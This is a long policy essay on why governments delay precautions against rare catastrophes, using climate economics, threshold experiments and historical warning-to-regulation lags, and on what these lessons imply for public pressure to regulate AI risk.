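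Even well-informed voters might have a reason to punish prevention. *Preventing Prevention* (Gailmard and Patty, 2019) presents a mathematical model in which voters cannot see a politician's motives. A mayor who wants a new levee may be protecting the town or rewarding a friend with a construction company. After a flood the need for a levee is obvious, but before one it is hard to tell which motive the mayor has. Voters in the model know they are getting too little prevention, yet they re-elect politicians who spend little on it and would punish those who spent more. The American survey offers little support for this explanation, since respondents rated the risk of misspent money below several other reasons for favouring relief.

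### Leaving the cost to other countries

Governments also wait because they hope others will do the work. Suppose a country pays $50 to avoid releasing a tonne of carbon dioxide that would have done $200 of damage worldwide. The world gains $150 overall, but if only a tenth of the damage would have fallen on that country, it has paid $50 to save itself $20. It would do better to emit the tonne and benefit from other countries' cuts, which economists call free riding. When every country faces this incentive, they are in a prisoner's dilemma, in which each acts in its own interest and all end up worse off. The worry that other countries would free ride strongly influenced the US Senate's 1997 vote on climate treaties.

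In *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty*, Barrett and Dannenberg (2012) tested whether the fear of a catastrophe can overcome free riding. They put 400 students in Magdeburg, Germany, into groups of ten. Each student could buy up to 20 poker chips for the common good, ten at €0.10 each and ten at €1 each. Every chip bought paid €0.05 to each group member. In the basic version, if the group bought fewer than 150 chips, disaster struck and each member lost €15. Before buying, students proposed a target for the group and pledged an amount of their own, but the pledges were not binding.

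When students know the threshold, each has a selfish reason to buy a fair share of the chips. Buying 15 chips costs €6. If the other nine have bought 15 each, a student who buys none saves the €6 but causes the disaster, losing €15 plus 75 cents because of the missing chips.

In other groups, a computerised wheel chose a threshold anywhere between 100 and 200 after everyone had bought. The group needs 200 chips to be safe, or 20 from each student. But a student who leaves out the ten expensive ones saves €10 and raises the chance of disaster by only 10 percentage points. The added risk costs the student €1.50 on average, and the missing chips cost another 50 cents. If all ten students reason this way, the group has only 100 chips and disaster is certain.

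| What students knew beforehand | Average target proposed | Average total pledged | Average total bought | Groups that avoided disaster |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold and size of loss | 152 | 147 | 151 | 8 of 10 |
| Threshold only | 149 | 144 | 156 | 10 of 10 |
| Size of loss only | 166 | 158 | 77 | 0 of 10 |
| Neither | 167 | 155 | 80 | 0 of 10 |

Students who did not know the threshold proposed and pledged slightly more than the others but bought about half as many chips. Sixteen of their 20 groups bought too few to have any chance of avoiding the loss. The other four had a chance of between 7 and 20 per cent, and all four lost when the wheel was spun. Uncertainty about the size of the loss made no significant difference.

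*Coordination under threshold uncertainty in a public goods game* reports that groups do especially badly when they do not know how likely each possible threshold is, though it helps if members signal early that they are willing to contribute. Barrett and Dannenberg's follow-up, *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*, tested the theoretical prediction that cooperation would survive a narrow range of possible thresholds and collapse once the range passed a certain width. The students behaved much as predicted. With the prices in the first experiment, the critical width is about 16 chips, for example from 142 to 158. If the range is wider, the last expensive chip costs its buyer more than it saves that buyer.

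Nobody knows how capable a machine must be before people could lose control of it, and experts disagree about the odds. The groups did worst under these conditions. If governments behave like the students, they will agree that loss of control must never happen, promise some restraint and then deliver less than they promised. Settling whether a takeover would kill everyone or only leave people powerless might do little for cooperation, since uncertainty about the loss hardly affected the students. Research into the threshold would help more, but only if it greatly narrowed the range.

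Students who play once for a few euros are a rough model of governments, which negotiate for decades and can punish one another. Barrett and Dannenberg suggest using that power, because a treaty can make cooperation worthwhile even when fear of catastrophe does not. A treaty can restrict trade with countries that refuse to join, as the ozone treaty does, or set a technical standard that becomes more attractive as more countries adopt it. An international agreement on ships reduced oil pollution through such a standard, because an owner gains little from a tanker that many ports will turn away. For AI, governments could withhold advanced chips from countries that stay outside a treaty, though this would work only if the countries that make the chips joined.

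### Concentrated costs and short terms

Within a country, the people who would pay for a measure are often few and well organised, while those who would gain are many and would hardly notice the benefit. Suppose a rule costs one company $100 million and saves 100 million people $2 each. The country is $100 million better off, but the company will hire lobbyists to fight the rule, and almost nobody will write to a politician to save $2.

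Washington State voted in 2018 on whether to charge large polluters $15 per tonne of carbon dioxide. Opponents, mainly oil companies, spent about $31 million, and roughly 57 per cent of voters rejected the charge. The spending may have mattered, but 59 per cent had rejected a different carbon tax two years earlier, when opponents spent far less. Many voters evidently disliked paying more for fuel, even without a large opposition campaign.

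Short terms of office are another common explanation for delay. A president who pays for a levee may have left office by the time it stops a flood. Healy and Malhotra found less support for this explanation than one might expect. About 45 per cent of preparedness money went to projects that began and ended within a single presidential term, and voters rewarded these no more than the rest. Voters also did not give much more credit for relief in the year before an election than for relief over the whole three years before it.

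Short terms do more obvious harm when a new government undoes the work of the last. Australia introduced a carbon price in 2012, and the next government abolished it in 2014. In the late 1990s, a US government programme called Project Impact gave communities grants of $500,000 or $1 million to prepare for disasters and involved local businesses and leaders in the work. The Democrats, who held the presidency, improved their vote more in participating counties than elsewhere between 1996 and 2000. This suggests that voters may reward preparation they can see, although those counties may have differed in other ways. The next administration cancelled the programme in February 2001, on the day of an earthquake near Seattle. The programme had reportedly helped to limit the damage from that earthquake.

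Many voters also place little value on distant benefits. *The Far Future Argument for Confronting Catastrophic Threats to Humanity* (Baum, 2015) cites a study in which people discounted lives saved 20 years later by 25 per cent a year, and those saved 100 years later by 8 per cent a year. At those rates, saving one life today is worth as much as saving about 87 lives in 20 years or 2,200 in a century. A politician who represented such voters' preferences would put off almost any expensive precaution with distant benefits.

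### Disasters too rare to learn from

Societies have overcome free riding and lobbying many times, often after learning from failure. Villagers who overfish a lake see their catches shrink, and after a few bad years they may agree on limits. Economists call this a "tragedy of the commons" because each user of a shared resource has a reason to take too much. In contrast, *The tragedy of the uncommons* (Wiener, 2016) describes disasters so rare and large that nobody gets the chance to learn from them. Wiener, a law professor at Duke University, attributes their neglect partly to psychology, since people have no example to recall and very large numbers of deaths tend to numb them.

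Wiener's other reason is that the law deters such disasters poorly. Companies usually take care because they may have to pay for the harm they do, but nobody could collect damages from a company after human extinction. Even if the courts survived, the company could not lose more than it owned. Suppose a company worth $1 trillion takes a 1 per cent risk of killing everyone in the United States. Its expected loss is at most $10 billion. If each life is valued at $10 million, the expected harm is $33 trillion, more than 3,000 times as much.

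Wiener expects experts to worry more than the public about rare catastrophes, which reverses the usual pattern with familiar dangers. Wiener thinks the best reason for early precautions is that people cannot learn from experience with such catastrophes, and that uncertainty alone is a weaker reason because people can often resolve it by waiting. Wiener also warns that a precaution against one catastrophe may make another more likely.

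This account fits asteroids better than climate change, because people can watch climate change as it happens. It fits AI only if people do not first learn the missing lessons from smaller accidents.

### What each year of delay costs

Delay is especially costly when a danger builds up over time. Much of the carbon dioxide that people release stays in the air for centuries, so warming depends mainly on the total they have emitted. Suppose people can emit 400 more units before they pass a temperature limit, and they now emit 40 a year. If they cut emissions to zero in a straight line over T years, the total is the area of a triangle:

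½ × 40 × T = 400, so T = 20.

If they carry on as before for five years, they use up 200 units. The remaining 200 allow only 10 years for a straight-line cut to zero.

| Years of waiting | Units left | Years to reach zero | Cut needed each year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 400 | 20 | 2 |
| 2 | 320 | 16 | 2.5 |
| 5 | 200 | 10 | 4 |
| 8 | 80 | 4 | 10 |
| 10 | 0 | 0 | All 40 at once |

Each year of waiting takes two years off the time available, because emissions during a straight-line cut average only half their starting level.

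For the 1.5 °C goal, the real figures are now near the bottom of this table. In late 2025 the Global Carbon Project estimated that people could emit 170 billion tonnes from the start of 2026 and still have an even chance of meeting the goal. Emissions of 43.3 billion tonnes in 2026 leave about 127 billion, enough for a straight-line cut to zero over about six years. For 2 °C the estimate was 1,055 billion tonnes, which leaves about 1,012 billion after 2026, enough for a cut over 47 years. At the start of 2020, the IPCC's estimate of 500 billion tonnes for 1.5 °C would have allowed about 25 years. Most of the difference comes from seven more years of emissions, and the rest from scientists lowering their estimate.

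Delay can also save money, which the table leaves out, because clean technology has become cheaper. Solar panels cost about 400 times as much in 1975 as in 2023, according to Second Thoughts' *To Address AI Risks, Draw Lessons From Climate Change*. A country that waited could therefore replace its coal plants for much less. But prices fell partly because other countries bought panels while they were still expensive. If every country had waited, prices would have taken much longer to fall.

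### When governments do act

Inertia has slowed climate policy without stopping it. When governments adopted the Paris Agreement in 2015, the UN Environment Programme expected warming of 3 to 3.5 °C by 2100 under the policies then in place. It now expects 2.8 °C under current policies. New policies and cheaper clean energy account for much of the improvement, although changes in method account for some.

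Measures pass more easily when they also do something people want now. Closing a coal plant cleans the air for its neighbours at once, whether or not any other country cuts its emissions. Baum calls such extra gains "co-benefits" and thinks people who worry about global catastrophes should look for them. He also recommends "mainstreaming", or adding a precaution to work already under way. For example, a coastal town revising its street plan can prepare for storm surges at the same time.

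Baum accepts that the distant future matters, but argues that most useful precautions can win support from people who care only about themselves or their communities, and would begin with the measures that require the least sacrifice.

Co-benefits do not always protect a policy once it has passed. The US Inflation Reduction Act of 2022 offered hundreds of billions of dollars for clean energy, and much of the investment that followed went to districts with Republican representatives. A Republican-controlled Congress still cut many of the act's tax credits short in 2025.

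### What carries over to AI

Invisible success is an even bigger problem for AI than for climate change. Governments can point to new wind farms and the jobs they create, but Second Thoughts observes that success in AI safety may amount to another year without an apocalypse. If voters mainly reward help that reaches them personally, they will give politicians little credit for preventing an AI takeover, since the benefit is invisible and shared by everyone.

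Free riding takes a different form with AI because only a few countries and companies can build the most capable systems. Each would suffer a larger share of the harm it caused than a typical country does from its own emissions. In the example of the tonne that costs $50 to cut, a country that suffered half the damage would save itself $100, so it would cut emissions without a treaty. But a country that holds back on AI gives up money and might also let its rivals gain a military or economic lead, which is a central fear in the competition between the United States and China.

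AI safety measures also cost much less than rebuilding the world's energy system, which takes trillions of dollars. Second Thoughts calls their cost trivial in comparison. That is reasonable for research and testing, but a long halt to AI development could mean giving up large profits and possibly cures for disease.

Some kinds of inertia might reduce the danger. Slow permits for data centres, for example, would delay more capable AI, although slow permits for wind farms prolong the use of fossil fuels. Slow lawmaking increases the danger from AI, since companies can keep building while governments decide whether to set limits.

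*Second Thoughts* doubts that safe AI will ever become cheaper than unsafe AI, the way clean energy has begun to undercut coal. This may be too pessimistic about everyday safety, because customers do not want a system that ignores instructions or deletes their files. They have much less reason to pay for protection against a takeover that would harm everyone, including customers of more careful companies.

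Co-benefits are harder to find as well. Baum lists them for each type of catastrophe, but the only one for new technologies is protection against other technological risks. For AI, though, better security against theft would also stop ordinary criminals, and accident reports would help developers fix their products. Such measures should be easier to pass than a ban, but politicians might choose them for their immediate benefits and then feel they had dealt with the larger danger.

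Of the lessons from climate change, the carbon arithmetic applies least to AI. Second Thoughts advised people in 2023 to "play a long game", building organisations and political relationships as climate campaigners had done over decades. But AI has no fixed budget from which to calculate how long they can take. Suppose safety research needs eight years of work that nobody can speed up, and dangerous machines will arrive in ten. Governments could then wait two years without harm, but if they waited three, the research would be unfinished when the machines arrived. Governments that know neither number cannot tell how long they can safely wait.

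## How long societies have taken to act on warnings

Past warnings give some idea of how long governments wait to act. The response lag is the time from the first credible warning of a danger to a binding measure that reduces it. For example, the British factory inspector Lucy Deane reported in 1898 that asbestos dust was injuring workers' lungs. Britain first required asbestos factories to control their dust in 1931, a response lag of 33 years.

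### Six response lags

The dates of the credible warning and the binding measure both involve judgement. In the table below, a warning is credible if someone with relevant knowledge named the danger and its cause and gave reasons that others could check, whether or not the danger later proved real. The European Environment Agency's *Late lessons from early warnings*, a collection of 14 case histories, likewise tries to judge warnings by what people knew at the time. A measure is binding if a national government or a treaty imposed it and the people able to reduce the danger had to obey.

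| Danger | First credible warning | First binding measure | Lag in years | Another way to count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recombinant DNA | 1974: biologists ask colleagues to suspend some experiments | 1976: US guidelines for federally funded research | 2 | – |
| Ozone-destroying chemicals | 1974: two chemists publish the theory | 1987: Montreal Protocol | 13 | 4, to the US ban on most spray cans |
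| Asteroids | 1980: scientists blame an impact for the end of the dinosaurs | 2005: US law requires NASA to search for smaller asteroids | 25 | 18, to NASA's own search target |
| Year-2000 fault | 1971: a programmer describes it in a computer journal | 1998: US presidential order to federal agencies | 27 | 5, from the first widely read warning |
| Asbestos (Britain) | 1898: Deane's report | 1931: dust regulations | 33 | 100, to the decision to ban it |
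| Leaded petrol (United States) | 1922: a chemist warns the Public Health Service | 1973: federal limit on health grounds | 51 | 2, to a ban in New York that did not last |

The median lag is 26 years, but it falls to four and a half years with the shorter counts for ozone, asteroids, the year-2000 fault and leaded petrol. Any figure for a typical lag therefore depends largely on which dates are chosen.

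The response to fears about recombinant DNA was the fastest of these cases, but also the least binding. The techniques let biologists combine genes from different organisms, and some feared they might accidentally create something that caused cancer. Quartz's *The Asilomar genetics conference offers hints for AI ethics* describes how a committee under the biochemist Paul Berg called for a voluntary pause in 1974. The next year, at a conference in Asilomar, California, scientists sorted experiments by risk and agreed on safeguards for each class. This led to official guidelines in 1976, but they applied only to researchers with federal funding.

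The asbestos rules of 1931 were binding, but inspectors brought only two prosecutions under them before 1969, Gee and Greenberg report in *Asbestos*. The rules also covered only parts of the manufacturing process and left out people who installed asbestos, who often breathed more dust. According to a Dutch estimate, the Netherlands would have avoided about 34,000 of an expected 52,600 victims if it had banned asbestos in 1965, when most experts accepted that it caused a deadly cancer, instead of in 1993.

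### How governments came to protect the ozone layer

Chlorofluorocarbons, or CFCs, seemed ideal for spray cans and refrigerators because they hardly react with anything. In 1974, before anyone had measured any loss of ozone, the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland worked out that the gases would drift up to the stratosphere, where sunlight would break them apart and release chlorine. A chlorine atom destroys an ozone molecule and then becomes free to destroy another, so one atom can remove many thousands. With less ozone, more ultraviolet light would reach the ground and cause skin cancer.

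CFC manufacturers had already begun to fund research on the chemicals. After the chemical company DuPont called a meeting in 1972, 19 producers set up a panel that eventually spent at least $20 million. But after Molina and Rowland called for a ban on CFC spray cans, manufacturers bought newspaper advertisements disputing the science, and a trade magazine suggested that the two chemists were Soviet agents. Andersen, Sherman and colleagues, who took part in the phase-out, give this account in *The global search and commercialization of alternatives and substitutes for ozone-depleting substances* (2018).

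American consumers and a few companies were the first to act on the warnings about CFCs. SC Johnson, which makes household products, broke with the rest of the industry and advertised its spray cans as safe for the ozone layer. Other companies followed, and nearly all had stopped using CFCs in spray cans by the time the government banned most such uses in 1978. The change was easy because the alternatives were cheaper. Canada, Sweden and the Netherlands also passed bans, but most of Europe kept using CFCs in spray cans. Makers of refrigerators and air conditioners insisted that they had no safe replacement.

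The danger then began to look smaller. In 1982 the US National Academy of Sciences estimated that continued growth in CFC use would destroy 5 to 9 per cent of the world's ozone over a century, according to Physics Today's *The Antarctic ozone hole*. Instruments in Antarctica had recorded a seasonal loss of about 20 per cent in 1981, but none of the scientists there published it at the time. Researchers who advised on policy did not expect the damage to start there, so they were not watching the readings. The British scientist Joe Farman and two colleagues reported the "ozone hole" in May 1985.

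In March 1985, 34 countries agreed on the Vienna Convention, two months before Farman's paper reported the Antarctic ozone hole. Many people think the hole led to the ozone treaties, and AI Impacts' *Examples of Warning Signs* (2023) lists the convention among its results. The convention committed countries to research and cooperation but set no limit on CFCs, so the hole may well explain why they went further in the Montreal Protocol of September 1987. They signed the protocol before anyone had proved that CFCs caused the hole. Farman had blamed CFCs without proof, and the aircraft measurements that firmly tied the hole to chlorine came out about two weeks after the signing.

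Because there were so few producers, the treaty could cover nearly all of the world's output even though only 24 countries and the European Commission signed it. Its trade restrictions gave outsiders a reason to join. Replacements were also affordable by then. A team of experts estimated in 1987 that they would cost three to five times as much as CFCs, which sold for $1.30 to $1.75 a kilogram. Even at the top of both ranges, replacing a kilogram of CFCs would add only $7 to the price of a product.

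The first version of the Montreal Protocol would have cut CFC use by only half. Governments tightened it repeatedly as better substitutes appeared, and by 2017 they had phased out 99 per cent of the chemicals it controls. Andersen and colleagues expect stratospheric chlorine and bromine to return to their pre-1980 levels around the middle of this century.

This is the most encouraging case in the table, but Farman, in *Halocarbons and Stratospheric Ozone*, credited "good fortune rather than good judgement". Governments could take 13 years to act because the damage was gradual and the ozone layer can recover. If the same chemicals had done irreversible harm within ten years, the same response would have come too late.

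### Szilárd's early warning

The physicist Leó Szilárd saw a danger even further ahead. He thought of the nuclear chain reaction in September 1933, while crossing a London street. If a neutron could make an atom release two neutrons, each of those could strike another atom, and the number of neutrons would double at every step. After 80 doublings, the reaction would involve 2⁸⁰ atoms, about as many as in half a kilogram of uranium, within a tiny fraction of a second. Bernstein (1987), in *Leo Szilard*, notes that this was five years before anyone discovered fission, the splitting of the atomic nucleus, and 12 years before the bomb.

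In 1934 Szilárd applied for a patent that mentioned explosives, and asked the British War Office to keep it secret. The War Office refused, but the Admiralty accepted the patent in 1936. Historians disagree about what the patent was for. According to MIRI's *New report* (2015), a summary of a study by Katja Grace, it is unclear whether Szilárd wanted to hide the technology or bring it to the military's attention, and the patent did neither. In *Interview with Alex Wellerstein*, the historian told Grace he was fairly sure that Szilárd wanted official interest and money.

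Most physicists ignored Szilárd's idea for five years. Wellerstein, who calls him "half-crank and half-visionary", thinks they had good reason, because nobody in 1934 had grounds to expect the scheme to work. The patent depended on a reaction that nobody knew to exist. Szilárd imagined something quite unlike fission, and several of the reactions he proposed would have released no energy.

German chemists split uranium in late 1938. Szilárd saw at once that this might be the missing reaction, and a small experiment confirmed that fission released extra neutrons. He asked other physicists not to publish such results, in case they helped Germany build a bomb. Americans, Britons and Danes agreed, but Frédéric Joliot-Curie in France refused and published his own measurement. MIRI believes that this paper led several governments to start weapons programmes. Still, the secrecy campaign led physicists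 to begin screening papers before publication, a practice the American bomb project later took over.

Szilárd's most famous action, the letter he and Albert Einstein wrote to President Roosevelt in August 1939, may have mattered least. Roosevelt then set up a committee to fund modest experiments. Wellerstein argues that the American bomb programme really began with a British report of 1941, and that it would have followed much the same timetable without the letter. MIRI thinks Szilárd's efforts probably slowed the German project somewhat, but Germany was far behind for other reasons.

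Szilárd's five years of thinking helped him understand fission faster than almost anyone else, but they had little effect on policy until other physicists could see a mechanism for themselves. It is hard to say whether he made the world safer, since he responded to a possible German bomb by pushing for an American one. Governments did not sign a treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons until 1968, 34 years after the patent.

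### Are such efforts doomed, or just rare?

Grace studied Szilárd as part of a search for precedents for work on AI risk. AI Impacts' *Examples of early action on risks* looks for past efforts with six features:

1. The danger is unlike earlier problems.
2. Highly regarded scientists are not very worried about it.
3. The prediction is complicated, more so than the basic physics of climate change.
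4. The response is useful only against that particular danger.
5. People get one attempt, with little feedback on whether it is working.
6. Work begins at least 15 years before people expect the danger to arrive.

Some critics think AI safety has all six features and that hardly any successful effort has had them. AI Impacts found only four cases that fit even moderately well, all concerning nuclear weapons. Three are Szilárd's patent, his secrecy campaign and his letter. The fourth is *The World Set Free*, a 1914 novel in which H. G. Wells described atomic bombs, though nobody knows whether he meant it to prevent anything.

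A shortage of successes would be worrying if many people had tried and failed. AI Impacts asks whether that happened but doesn't answer, and four cases are too few to tell. These four are not independent, and the secrecy campaign partly succeeded, so together they amount to little more than one trial with a mixed result. Four independent failures in a row might be evidence against such efforts, since that would happen only once in 16 tries if the efforts worked half the time.

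Rarity seems the more likely explanation. Few people will spend years on a complicated prediction that leading scientists do not take seriously, and fewer still will fund the work. The list also picks out difficult cases, since an effort with no feedback and no other use may achieve nothing if the prediction is slightly wrong. None of the six cases in the table has all these features. Molina and Rowland could check their theory against measurements, and Berg's committee consisted of leading scientists in the field they were worried about.

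Work on AI has fewer of these features than it did in 2015. Many AI researchers now take the risk of extinction seriously, and safety researchers can test their methods on existing systems. If Ord's median date of 2038 is right, work that starts now would also no longer count as early by AI Impacts' standard. Szilárd's situation in 1939, when fission had been discovered and war was close, is therefore a better comparison than his situation in 1934.

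### What separates short lags from long ones

The six cases differ in too many ways to show why societies acted when they did, but they cast doubt on some simple explanations, including the idea that governments act once people die.

In October 1924, five workers at a Standard Oil laboratory in New Jersey died within about a week after making tetraethyl lead, the additive in leaded petrol. Another 35 had severe symptoms of poisoning, including hallucinations. The response, which Needleman and Gee recount in *Lead in petrol 'makes the mind give way'*, was very fast but collapsed within two years. New York banned the fuel, and in May 1925 the Surgeon General called a conference, after which the producer suspended sales. A government committee then spent seven months studying 252 people and found no good grounds for a ban. It warned that longer exposure might still prove harmful and asked for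 further publicly funded research. The Public Health Service never did it, and for the next 40 years the companies that profited from lead paid for all the studies.

Societies can be slow to act even when a substitute exists. Thomas Midgley, the General Motors chemist who developed leaded petrol, had praised alcohol blends in 1921 for stopping engine knock. After the company invested in lead, he denied that any alternative existed. Some American oil refineries were using mineral wool instead of asbestos by the 1940s, half a century before the European bans on asbestos. A substitute seems to help most when the companies that sell the dangerous product expect to profit from its replacement, as the largest CFC producers did.

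Societies can also be slow to act when no industry opposes action. Nobody profits from asteroid strikes, and searching for asteroids cost NASA only a few million dollars a year. Yet after the physicist Luis Alvarez and colleagues argued in 1980 that an impact had killed the dinosaurs, NASA took 18 years to adopt a target of finding 90 per cent of nearby asteroids more than a kilometre wide. Seeing a comet crash into Jupiter in 1994 probably helped persuade it to do so. NASA met that target around 2010, but it had found fewer than half of the asteroids over 140 metres wide by the 2020 deadline set in a later law.

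It mattered more whether somebody had both the authority and the duty to act. *A Personal Perspective on the Initial Federal Health-Based Regulation to Remove Lead* (Bridbord and Hanson, 2009) reports that no US agency had a clear mandate to protect the public from environmental hazards before 1970. The new Environmental Protection Agency gave the job of regulating leaded petrol to Bridbord and Hanson, two recent recruits, mainly because nobody else was available. In October 1973 a court ordered the agency to decide within 30 days, and it issued the limit on lead in petrol in December. New cars would soon need unleaded petrol anyway, because lead ruins catalytic converters. The industry warned that as many as 50 refineries might close, but only one, which was small and old, did so, supposedly because of the rules. Japan had acted even earlier, according to the Oxford Lead Symposium.

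The government already had authority over recombinant DNA research. Most of the researchers worked in public institutions, so it could attach conditions to their grants. Quartz points out that most AI researchers work for private companies. In that respect AI is closer to leaded petrol, although it is more like the CFC industry in having few leading developers.

A dangerous product is also harder to restrict when its harm appears long after exposure. Asbestos diseases appear 10 to 40 years after people breathe the dust. Whenever a study found illness, factory owners could reply that they had since reduced the dust and that conditions were now safe. Nobody could disprove this for another few decades, by which time conditions had changed again. Gee and Greenberg call this gap the "latency lacuna". AI developers could make a similar argument with each new model, though it would not take decades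 to find out if they were wrong.

### Missing cases and false alarms

Well-known delays in acting on warnings are a biased sample, because historians usually study warnings that people wrongly ignored. The European Environment Agency's 14 cases were all of this kind, and many of the authors had taken part in the events they described. The agency's *Twelve late lessons* concludes that the delays lasted years or decades, and sometimes more than a century. That may be accurate for these cases but may not be typical of warnings in general.

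Looking only at disasters can make governments seem slower to act on correct warnings than they are. Suppose governments act on ten warnings after five years and prevent the harm, but act on another ten after 50 years, too late to prevent it. The average lag is 27.5 years, but a historian who looks only at disasters will find the second ten and report an average of 50. A table of completed lags can also make governments seem faster than they are, because it leaves out dangers they have still not dealt with.

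When a precaution works, the danger may afterwards look imaginary. The agency heard that the year-2000 computer fault might have been a false alarm, and people still argue about whether it was. The programmer Robert Bemer had described the problem in 1971, but few managers paid attention until the consultant Peter de Jager wrote about it in a popular computer magazine in 1993. Repairs then cost an estimated $300 billion worldwide. Sceptics point out that Italy and South Korea started late and spent much less than the United States, yet had little trouble. Defenders reply that these countries depended less on old custom-built programs and benefited from software that companies elsewhere had already repaired.

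The year 2000 bug did cause some failures. A hospital computer in Sheffield miscalculated the ages of pregnant women and gave more than 150 of them the wrong risk of having a baby with Down's syndrome. But the experience of countries that prepared less suggests that many organisations could have waited and fixed minor systems when they broke. This is weaker evidence about banks and power companies, where even a short failure could have spread.

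Recombinant DNA is just as hard to classify. Berg wrote in 2008 that researchers had gone decades without a major reported accident, and called the guidelines remarkably effective. But officials had begun relaxing them within a few years of issuing them, as experiments suggested that the original fears were exaggerated. The danger with the shortest lag in the table may therefore never have been very large.

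Other alarms were plainly wrong. In *The Population Bomb* (1968), the biologist Paul Ehrlich predicted that hundreds of millions of people would starve to death in the 1970s, whatever anyone did. Famines killed several million people in that decade, far fewer than he predicted. New varieties of wheat helped India raise its harvest from about 12 million tonnes in 1965 to 20 million in 1970. The danger may have been real, and plant breeders may have prevented the famine, but the forecast was still wrong because Ehrlich had ruled out preventing it.

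Fear of overpopulation also did harm. India's population programme, which foreign lenders had encouraged, sterilised more than 8 million people in a single year during the emergency of 1975–77, many under pressure or by force. In 1976, less than a year after the first warning, the United States vaccinated about 45 million people against a swine flu epidemic that never came. The vaccine probably caused several hundred cases of a paralysing nerve disease, so acting quickly does not prove that a government judged the risk well.

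Nobody has a reliable count of false alarms. In the European Environment Agency's second volume of case histories, published in 2013, Steffen Foss Hansen and Joel Tickner examined 88 supposed false alarms and judged that only four, including swine flu, had in fact been false alarms. However, they counted only alarms that had led to regulation, so they left out predictions that governments ignored and that never came true. Such predictions are probably common, and officials have them in mind when deciding whether to take the next warning seriously.

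If one warning in 100 is correct, then under the expected-loss rule, acting on all of them is worthwhile only if a disaster would cost more than 100 times as much as a precaution. A telescope survey that costs a few million dollars a year can easily pass that test, but few governments could justify halting a major industry on the same odds.

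## Whether public pressure over AI is likely to act in time

In the historical cases, governments took between two years and half a century to act on a warning, so nobody can predict from history alone when they will limit dangerous AI. Voters could shorten the wait, but only if they care enough about AI to reward or punish politicians for their handling of it.

### How opinion becomes law

Most polls measure what people believe. Politicians pay more attention to salience, which is how high an issue ranks among the things people vote or act on. A voter who thinks AI is dangerous but chooses a candidate because of petrol prices gives that candidate no reason to regulate AI. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) cites research showing that elites and institutions mostly decide what happens on low-salience issues.

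A shocking event can suddenly draw public attention to a problem. The political scientist John Kingdon argued in *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984) that laws tend to pass when people recognise a problem, somebody has a proposal ready and politicians have a reason to act, all at the same time. In the early 1960s Senator Estes Kefauver was struggling to pass a bill on the safety and price of medicines. In July 1962 Americans learned that thalidomide, a sedative sold in many other countries, had caused severe birth defects. Congress was able to pass a stronger safety law by that October partly because Kefauver had already prepared a bill.

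Even a shocking event may not lead to a new law. After a gunman killed 20 children and six adults at Sandy Hook Elementary School in December 2012, about nine in ten Americans told pollsters they wanted background checks on all gun buyers. The following April a proposal to extend the checks won 54 votes in the Senate, six short of the 60 it needed. Opponents of gun control were fewer, but more of them voted on that issue alone.

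Some campaigners hope for a tipping point, a share of committed people beyond which everyone else follows. The sociologist Damon Centola and colleagues tested the idea in *Experimental Evidence for Tipping Points in Social Convention* (2018), with 194 people in ten online groups. A computer repeatedly paired group members at random and showed each pair a picture of a face. Partners won a little money if they typed the same name for it and lost a little if they didn't. Once a group had settled on a name, people working with the researchers began to insist on another. When they made up clearly less than a quarter of the group, hardly anyone followed them. At about a quarter or more, most of the others switched.

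This is good evidence that a minority can overturn a convention, but a law on AI differs from a convention in several ways. The players gained by matching one another and had no reason to care which name won, whereas AI companies could lose billions from a strict law. No second group of confederates insisted on keeping the old name. The threshold is also not fixed, since it rises in the researchers' own model if people remember more of their past encounters. And the confederates used the new name in every round, which takes far more commitment than telling a pollster you are worried.

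### Belief without votes

That last difference matters for interpreting one poll on AI. The Argument's *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (2026) reports a survey of 3,008 registered American voters from May 29 to June 3. Twenty-seven per cent thought AI was likely to drive humanity extinct, which is more than Centola's quarter, but only 6 per cent named AI as one of their two top issues.

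Since 25 per cent of voters expected extinction without ranking AI in their top two issues, only about 2 per cent, or some 60 people in the sample, both expected extinction and ranked AI that high. So about 7 per cent of those who expected extinction put AI in their top two, compared with between 5 and 6 per cent of everyone else. These figures are small and rounded, so there may be no real difference. Thinking that AI will probably end humanity seems to have had almost no effect on how people ranked the issue.

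Respondents could choose only two issues, so these figures don't distinguish somebody who would have put AI third from somebody who never thinks about it. Some respondents may also have thought that no politician could do anything about AI. Lakshya Jain, who directs the magazine's political data, expects opinion to change when people see effects in their own lives. Jain points out that ending the constitutional right to abortion was unpopular before the Supreme Court did it in 2022, but polls had not shown how badly it would hurt Republicans. The same survey has slight evidence of this pattern for AI. Voters opposed banning automation in most industries, except software engineering and manufacturing, the two already most exposed to AI. Jain's colleague Kobe Yank-Jacobs fears that it will take a crisis to make AI a leading issue.

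Concern about AI is widespread, though not always deep. Labow (2026), in *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*, reports a late September survey of 2,140 adults by AP-NORC, a polling centre run by the Associated Press and the research organisation NORC. It found that 64 per cent thought AI was developing too quickly and 8 per cent too slowly. Majorities of Democrats (76 per cent) and Republicans (54 per cent) said it was too fast, and about eight in ten adults wanted the government to prioritise keeping AI under human control. On handling AI, 23 per cent preferred the Democrats and 21 per cent the Republicans. But 39 per cent trusted neither party to handle it well, so those among them who want slower development have no party to reward with their votes.

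Campaigners can try to raise salience by changing their message. In October 2025 Trippenbach and colleagues tested 18 messages on 1,063 Americans, three on each of six themes: children, extinction, inequality, jobs, mental health and weapons of mass destruction. Each person saw 15 sets of four messages and picked the most and least compelling in each. Messages about jobs did best, followed by those about children. Extinction came last overall, and last or second to last in most groups, but it came fourth among people aged 18 to 24.

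The method ranks messages against one another, so a message in last place may still move some people. Choosing a message in an online survey also takes much less effort than writing to a member of Congress. In focus groups, people who worried about their jobs rarely saw the problem as political, because they thought it was up to them to retrain. Google searches do provide some evidence from behaviour. Trippenbach and colleagues found that searches for "AI regulation" stayed near zero through years of well-publicised warnings about extinction, then rose in August 2025 when newspapers covered suicides linked to chatbots.

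If campaigners follow this advice, they may win laws that do little about loss of control. A ban on romantic chatbots for children would not restrict the most capable systems. A duty to report accidents, or a regulator with the power to block a dangerous model, would help with both kinds of harm. Trippenbach and colleagues are betting that public anger about jobs and children will create demand for measures that address both.

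### Warnings and promises since September

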